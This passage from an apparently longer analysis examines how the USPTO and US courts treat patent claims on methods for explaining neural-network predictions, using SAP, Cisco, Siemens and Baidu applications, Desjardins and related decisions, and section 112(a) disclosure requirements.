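Section 101 of the United States patent statute allows patents on processes, machines, manufactured articles and compositions of matter. The statute has no list of exclusions like the one in the European Patent Convention, but courts have held that nobody can patent a law of nature, a natural phenomenon or an abstract idea. Inventors of explanation methods mainly have trouble with the exception for abstract ideas. The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) judges eligibility separately from novelty and obviousness, so an examiner can agree that a way of explaining predictions is new and not obvious and still reject the claim as ineligible.

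### The examiner's questions in order

The current test goes back to *Alice v. CLS Bank*, a Supreme Court decision of 2014. Kim (2025), in *Reminders on evaluating subject matter eligibility of claims under 35 U.S.C. 101*, told examiners of software inventions how to apply it. (Charles Kim is the office's Deputy Commissioner for Patents.) The examiner gives the words of the claim their broadest reasonable meaning, checks that the claim belongs to one of the four categories, and then asks up to three questions:

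1. *Does the claim recite an abstract idea?* The office recognises three groups: mathematical concepts, certain methods of organising human activity, and mental processes, which are steps a person could practically carry out in their head or with pen and paper.
2. *If so, does the claim as a whole turn the idea into a practical application?* The usual way to show this is an improvement to computers or to another technology.
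3. *If not, do the remaining features add significantly more than the idea?* Routine steps such as receiving and storing data don't.

A claim can involve mathematics without reciting it. Kim's example is the step "training the neural network in a first stage using the first training set", which relies on calculations but doesn't state any. A step that names backpropagation and gradient descent, two standard calculations used in training, does recite mathematics. Detail can therefore hurt a drafter on the first question, but it helps on the second, where the examiner considers whether the claim covers a particular way of getting a result or only the idea of the result.

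The lender's four-step claim, which ends by displaying the input with the larger share of the refusal score, would probably fail. Dividing a score into shares is mathematics. The computer and screen only do the calculation and show the result, and the network's decisions don't change. Kim told examiners to reject a claim in a close case only if it is more likely than not to be ineligible, but this case doesn't look close.

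### SAP's relevance scores

SAP's application 17/555,245, *Method and System for Local Explainability of Neural Network Prediction Field*, claims a version of passing relevance back through a network. Prosecution Insights, a commercial service that reproduces the office's letters, has the latest rejection. Besides the steps already described, which end with a "local explanation", the amended claim 1 requires the computer to use the network's weights and biases to pass the relevance back. The computer then combines the scores that reach the first layer with the input's values to get a relevance for each feature. The claim calls this a dot product, although a dot product would strictly give only one number. The computer also presents the explanation to a user, receives the user's response and updates the network based on that response.

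SAP argued that nobody can carry out such layer-by-layer calculations mentally. The examiner answered that the claim describes some of the steps so generally that a person could do them with pen and paper, and that the others are mathematics. People would have little need for SAP's invention if they could work out these scores for a large network unaided, and Kim had warned examiners not to treat steps that people can't practically perform as mental processes. But the claim sets no minimum size, so it also covers network B, where similar shares took a few lines of arithmetic. Winning this point would have gained SAP little, because mathematics also counts as an abstract idea.

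On the more important question of practical application, SAP argued that its invention improved neural networks by making them explainable and raising their performance. The examiner held that the claim used the network as a tool for mathematical analysis and did not improve its structure, training technique or efficiency. The examiner also treated presenting an explanation as mere output.

The last step of the claim does change the network, but the claim doesn't specify how. If a loan officer reads an explanation and clicks "wrong", the computer might retrain the network without the top-ranked feature, reduce a weight or collect more data. The claim would cover all of these, so the examiner's objection to this step seems fair.

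On the third question, the examiner regarded the other features as conventional computer functions. SAP had persuaded the examiner to withdraw an obviousness rejection, so abstractness was the only remaining ground for rejection.

The examiner didn't discuss whether the explanations would be faithful, and under claim 20 they may not be. In that version, the computer passes the scores back without using the values that the neurons computed, so two applicants with the same output get the same scores at the first layer. In the lender's network, applicants at (2, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.2) both have an output of 1. If the computer then multiplies each score by the matching input, it gives their late payments the same relevance. But removing the late payments leaves the first applicant's output unchanged and lowers the second's to 0.9.

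### The European counterpart

SAP applied for a European patent on the invention in December 2022, and the EPO published the application as EP 4198836 in June 2023. The EPO's record of *Method and System for Local Explainability of Neural Network Prediction Field* lists the published application but no granted patent. The search report classes a 2019 paper by Huber and colleagues on selective layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) as casting doubt on inventive step by itself, and lists the original 2015 LRP paper only as background.

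The American examiner dropped the obviousness objection but kept the one about abstract ideas, while the European search found a paper that might make the invention obvious. These results are only roughly comparable, because SAP amended its American claims in March 2026, long after the European search. The search report also isn't a decision, and a European examiner would still have to consider which features solve a technical problem.

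### "Merely another abstract idea"

Cisco's application 17/684,635 covers a way to explain a prediction with an example and rules. Prosecution Insights' *Artificial Intelligence with Explainability Insights* (2026) reproduces the claim, in which a computer compares the values that one layer of a model computed for an input with stored values for the training examples, and picks a similar example. A trainable logic model builds Boolean rules, which join conditions with words such as "and" and "or". A screen then shows the prediction, the example and the rules together. For a photograph of a woodpecker, it might show another woodpecker and the rule "red crown and barred wings".

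Cisco argued that this solved a technical problem, and that no person could compare inputs within the model's learned representation. The examiner replied that the claim doesn't include such a representation and has too little detail about how the computer builds the rules. The examiner wrote that explaining AI, "as currently recited, is merely another abstract idea", and not a technology being improved.

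The words "as currently recited" imply that a more detailed claim might be accepted. But if explaining AI isn't a technology, detail alone won't help, because a better explanation would never count as a technological improvement. The examiner didn't make clear whether the objection was to the claim's lack of detail or to treating explanation as a technology.

The examiner also rejected the claim as obvious from two papers. One describes a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with learned examples, and the other describes a network that learns logical rules. The examiner cited the documents containing the papers' figures as the claimed display device, which is a strained match because the claim describes a user's screen that shows three things at once.

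### "Transparent" as a claim term

Siemens claims contrastive LRP in application 17/294,746. According to Prosecution Insights' *Verification of Classification Decisions in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026), the computer maps the image regions that count towards a class, makes another map for a "virtual" opposite class, and computes the difference to produce a "verification signal". This signal is supposed to help decide whether relying on the network is secure. Siemens amended the claim to add that the signal makes the network's decision "transparent and retraceable" by identifying the regions that contributed to it.

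Siemens listed seven improvements, including a solution to the black-box problem, better debugging, and a cut in processing time from 30 seconds to 0.1824 seconds. The examiner answered that the features behind most of these improvements were mathematics or mental judgement, and that an abstract idea can't supply its own inventive concept. The examiner also said that Siemens hadn't claimed the dedicated graphics processor that made this speed possible, and that claiming one wouldn't have helped. The first of these two statements is puzzling, since claims 14 and 15 do require such a processor.

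The examiner gave the word "transparent" in Siemens's claims no weight on eligibility because it only states an intended result. They also rejected the claims as unclear, partly because neither the claims nor the description set a standard for how transparent a decision must be. The examiner suggested replacing "secure" with "satisfies a security criterion" but offered no substitute for "transparent". One possible standard would be a minimum gain in how well users predict the network's outputs, though Siemens would then have had to show that its maps achieve it.

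### Baidu's path through the neurons

Baidu's application 18/070,775 claims a path as the explanation. *Interpretation Method for Neural Network Model, Electronic Device and Storage Medium* (Prosecution Insights, 2026) reproduces a version in which each layer has several candidate concepts. Baidu's description equates these with the layer's neurons. The computer starts at the output, works out how the candidates in the layer below relate to the concept already chosen, chooses again, and repeats this backwards until it has a "key inference path".

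Baidu argued that the claim had a practical use in classifying objects from their attributes. The examiner replied that the words about classification appeared only in the claim's introduction and didn't limit it, that people can classify objects mentally, and that supplying the attributes is just gathering data.

The examiner also held that the 2015 LRP paper had disclosed the whole method, because LRP also works backwards layer by layer. Baidu objected that the paper doesn't describe its loop or its stopping rule, but this was a weak objection because any such procedure has to stop when it runs out of layers. Baidu might have done better to argue that LRP divides relevance among the neurons without having to choose between them. For the applicant at (2, 1), LRP sends 3 to one of network B's inner neurons and −2 to the other. A path that kept only the neuron with 3 would differ from LRP,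 but it would also leave out the neuron that caps the score.

### How much four applications can show

| Application | Filed | Latest letter | Objections besides abstractness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP, 17/555,245 | December 2021 | Final rejection, 6 May 2026 | None |
| Cisco, 17/684,635 | March 2022 | Non-final rejection, 24 March 2026 | Obvious |
| Siemens, 17/294,746 | May 2021 | Final rejection, 29 December 2025 | Unclear |
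| Baidu, 18/070,775 | November 2022 | Non-final rejection, 20 February 2026 | Not new |

Prosecution Insights last updated these pages in April and May 2026, so the office's register may list later steps. A "final" rejection doesn't end an application. Cisco received one in September 2025, then requested and obtained another round of examination. SAP had until 6 November 2026 at the latest to reply to its rejection.

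Four cases can't establish how often the office refuses claims of this kind. They aren't a random sample, and they aren't fully independent, because one supervisor signed the letters to SAP and Siemens and another signed those to Cisco and Baidu. Prosecution Insights shows how small samples can mislead, since it gives SAP's rejected application a 100 per cent probability of grant based on the only two cases the application's examiner had finished.

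### Recentive and Desjardins

Two decisions from 2025 treat machine learning patents differently. In April, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, ruled in *Recentive v. Fox* on patents that used machine learning to schedule events and draw up television network maps. Legal 500's *AI Patent Claims* (2026) reports that the court rejected claims that apply established machine learning methods to a new kind of data without improving the models. The speed and efficiency of ordinary machine learning didn't count as an improvement. A claim that applies a known attribution formula to loan refusals would have the same weakness.

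In *Ex parte Desjardins*, a USPTO appeals panel that included the office's director, John Squires, considered a way of training one model on several tasks in turn. If a lender trains its mortgage network on car loans, the new training may overwrite the weights that made it good at mortgages, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. The claimed method adjusted the model for the new task while protecting its performance on the old one. Kim (2025) explained the outcome to all examiners in *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (the MPEP is their manual). The panel agreed that the claim recited mathematics, but found a practical application because the method improved how the model itself operates. It also gave the method credit for reducing storage and complexity.

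The office made *Ex parte Desjardins* binding on its examiners and appeal board in November 2025, according to USPTO's *PTAB designates as precedential an Appeals Review Panel decision* (2025). The decision did not win the applicants their patent, because the panel left an obviousness rejection in place, as Barnes & Thornburg's *new eyes on ai* points out. That fits the panel's view that novelty, obviousness and disclosure are the "traditional and appropriate tools" for limiting patents, quoted in IPWatchdog's *Squires’ Application of Section 101 in Ex parte Desjardins Bodes Well* (2025).

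Kim's notice took effect on 5 December 2025, before any of the four letters in the table, but none of the examiners mentions *Desjardins* when answering the applicants' arguments. The decision might not have helped the applicants. SAP's relevance scores don't change the network until the vague updating step, and Siemens emphasised in two claims that its method doesn't modify the network's structure. That is convenient for users, but it makes it harder to argue that the method improves how the network itself operates.

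An applicant could argue instead that finding faults in neural networks is a technical field, and that a better way to find them improves that field. In its guidance, the office allows for improvements to "any other technology or technical field", and it accepts network intrusion detection as one such field. It seems arbitrary to accept tools that find intruders in a computer network but exclude tools that find a copyright tag distorting a neural network. The argument is weaker for a letter to a borrower, because the letter doesn't lead anyone to repair anything.

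Three Federal Circuit decisions of 2026 are less encouraging:

- In *Columbia v. Gen Digital*, decided in March, the court disregarded improvements to malware detection that the relevant claims didn't require, according to Legal 500. It sent the case back for a decision on whether the claims add significantly more.
- In *Dental Monitoring v. Align*, decided in July, requiring more than 1,000 dental images for training didn't rescue the claims. Mondaq's *Federal Circuit Finds AI-Based Dental Monitoring Patent Claims Ineligible Under Section 101* notes that this decision isn't a precedent.
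- In *In re McFadden*, the court held that improving generic calculations on a standard computer is still abstract, as Mondaq's *USPTO And Federal Circuit Decisions Reveal Patent Eligibility Parameters For AI Use* reports.

*McFadden* is a problem for anyone who invents a more faithful attribution formula, because an examiner could describe the formula as only a better calculation. On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to the Federal Circuit's treatment of computer-related inventions (Brachmann, 2026, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis*). The office's memos guide its examiners but don't bind the courts, so a court could still invalidate an explanation patent granted under *Desjardins*. Attorneys told Davis that AI inventions had better prospects than a year earlier but that persuading the office could still be difficult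 (Davis, 2026, *Even As USPTO Touts 'Open Door,' AI Faces Eligibility Hurdles*).

### What the granted patents claim

Several of the American patents described earlier cover ways of explaining predictions, and most of them claim more than a calculation on a finished network. Two of Equifax's patents cover adjusting the network or constraining its training, and one of FICO's covers simplifying the network's inner neurons. These steps change the network, whereas calculating SAP's relevance scores does not. IBM's patent on customer rationales also covers sending recommended actions to whoever can carry them out.

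This difference is consistent with *Desjardins*, but it doesn't prove why the patents succeeded. Equifax and IBM obtained theirs before 2023, under different guidance for examiners, and courts may not have tested any of the patents. FICO's 2025 patent on "providing insights" shows that the office can grant a patent whose aim is to inform people. It is also unsettled whether monotone training improves a network in the way the *Desjardins* panel meant. The training makes reason codes more dependable, but the panel credited benefits that a computer has even if nobody reads its output.

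The office's Example 47, about detecting anomalies with a neural network, shows that acting on a result can make a claim eligible. Claim 2, which the office treats as ineligible, trains the network, detects and analyses anomalies, and outputs the analysis. In claim 3, the computer uses the detection to drop malicious packets and block their source. Kim cites claim 3 as improving network intrusion detection as a whole, in contrast to the claims in *Recentive*.

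SAP could move its claim in this direction by specifying the update. For instance, when a user marks a feature as irrelevant, the computer could mask that feature in every training example, retrain the network, and keep the new version only if it makes fewer errors on test cases without the feature. The claim would then describe a particular way of repairing a network. Competitors could still display relevance scores, as long as they didn't also repair the network that way.

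### Evidence from experts

Applicants can also support their case with a sworn statement, which the office calls a subject matter eligibility declaration. According to Rogitz's *USPTO Updates Its SMED Guidance* (2026), the USPTO issued two memos on these declarations in December 2025, and Squires updated the advice to applicants in April 2026. Submitting one is voluntary, and Mondaq's *USPTO Patent Eligibility Guidance* notes that the office can't penalise applicants who don't.

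Another memo and a flowchart followed on 29 September 2026. National Law Review's *USPTO SMED Update* reduces the flowchart to three questions: whether the applicant has proved a relevant fact, whether the claim requires the feature that the fact concerns, and whether the expert is explaining something already in the application or adding something new.

An expert for SAP could measure how much memory a computer saves by not storing the neurons' values. That measurement would be factual evidence, unlike a statement that claim 1 is patent eligible, which is a legal conclusion. It would support claim 20, which excludes those values, but not claim 1, which doesn't. It would also count only if SAP's original application described the feature well enough for a skilled reader to recognise the saving. An expert could also test whether an explanation method finds the right cause more often than earlier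 methods do. A positive result would be useful evidence of faithfulness, but the examiner would still have to accept that finding the cause is a technological improvement.

### Describing a method for a network nobody understands

An invention that is eligible for a patent must still meet two requirements in section 112(a) of the patent statute. The written description must show that the inventor had invented what they claim. The application must also enable skilled people to make and use the invention without undue experimentation. Whether experimentation is undue depends on factors such as the breadth of the claims, the predictability of the field and the presence of working examples. Rao and Hopfinger (2026) ask in *Disclosing the undisclosable* how inventors can meet these requirements for systems whose workings they can't follow.

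The inventor of an explanation method has to describe the method, not the reasons behind a particular network's weights. Inventors can do this even though they start by saying that nobody understands the network. The formulas for LRP, for example, worked on networks A and B without anyone deciding what the inner neurons meant.

Rao and Hopfinger summarise decisions of the office's appeal board that suggest how much detail an application needs. In *Ex parte Kirti* (2021), the claims broadly required a trained model that assigns users to groups. The board found the description sufficient because it gave the training method, inputs and desired outputs, and people skilled in the field already knew how to train such models. In *Ex parte Allen* (2021), the claims scored a patient's medications to decide which to remove from a list. The description left the weights to be set by an expert, "a machine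 learning process, or the like", and the board found that inadequate because the scoring was the inventive part.

A claim to "determining impact scores" as a new way of explaining predictions is closer to *Allen*. The description needs the formula for the scores and should cover cases such as a neuron whose contributions add up to zero. If the scores are conventional and the inventor only trains an ordinary network to put them into words, *Kirti* is more helpful.

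*Ex parte Lev* (2024) makes that second route less safe. It concerned finding anomalies with generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other. The board upheld a rejection for lack of enablement even though these networks were well known, with over 10,000 results on Google Scholar. The examiner had listed 18 missing items, including the loss functions, the architecture and an analysis of whether training would converge. The board refused to let the applicants treat the networks as a black box and describe only what was new about the data. An inventor of a system with a selector and a predictor should therefore describe how both train, including what stops them from developing a code between them.

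In SAP's case, the examiner cited the paragraph of the description containing the relevance formula as evidence that the claimed step was a mathematical concept. A drafter can't sensibly avoid this objection by leaving the formula out, because the application might then fail under section 112(a). The *Desjardins* claim also recited mathematics but passed at the next question, so it is better to disclose the formula and explain what it improves.

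Training the same system twice can produce different networks, and a trained explainer may give the same applicant two different rationales. That doesn't necessarily defeat enablement if the claim only requires some rationale. If the claim requires a faithful one, the description must teach how to get faithful results across the full range of networks claimed, and the networks' opacity makes it hard to check whether the results are faithful. Some claims may be impossible to support, such as one to a fast method that finds the smallest sufficient set of inputs for every network. The hardness result described earlier applies to that problem, and no description could teach such a method because nobody knows one.
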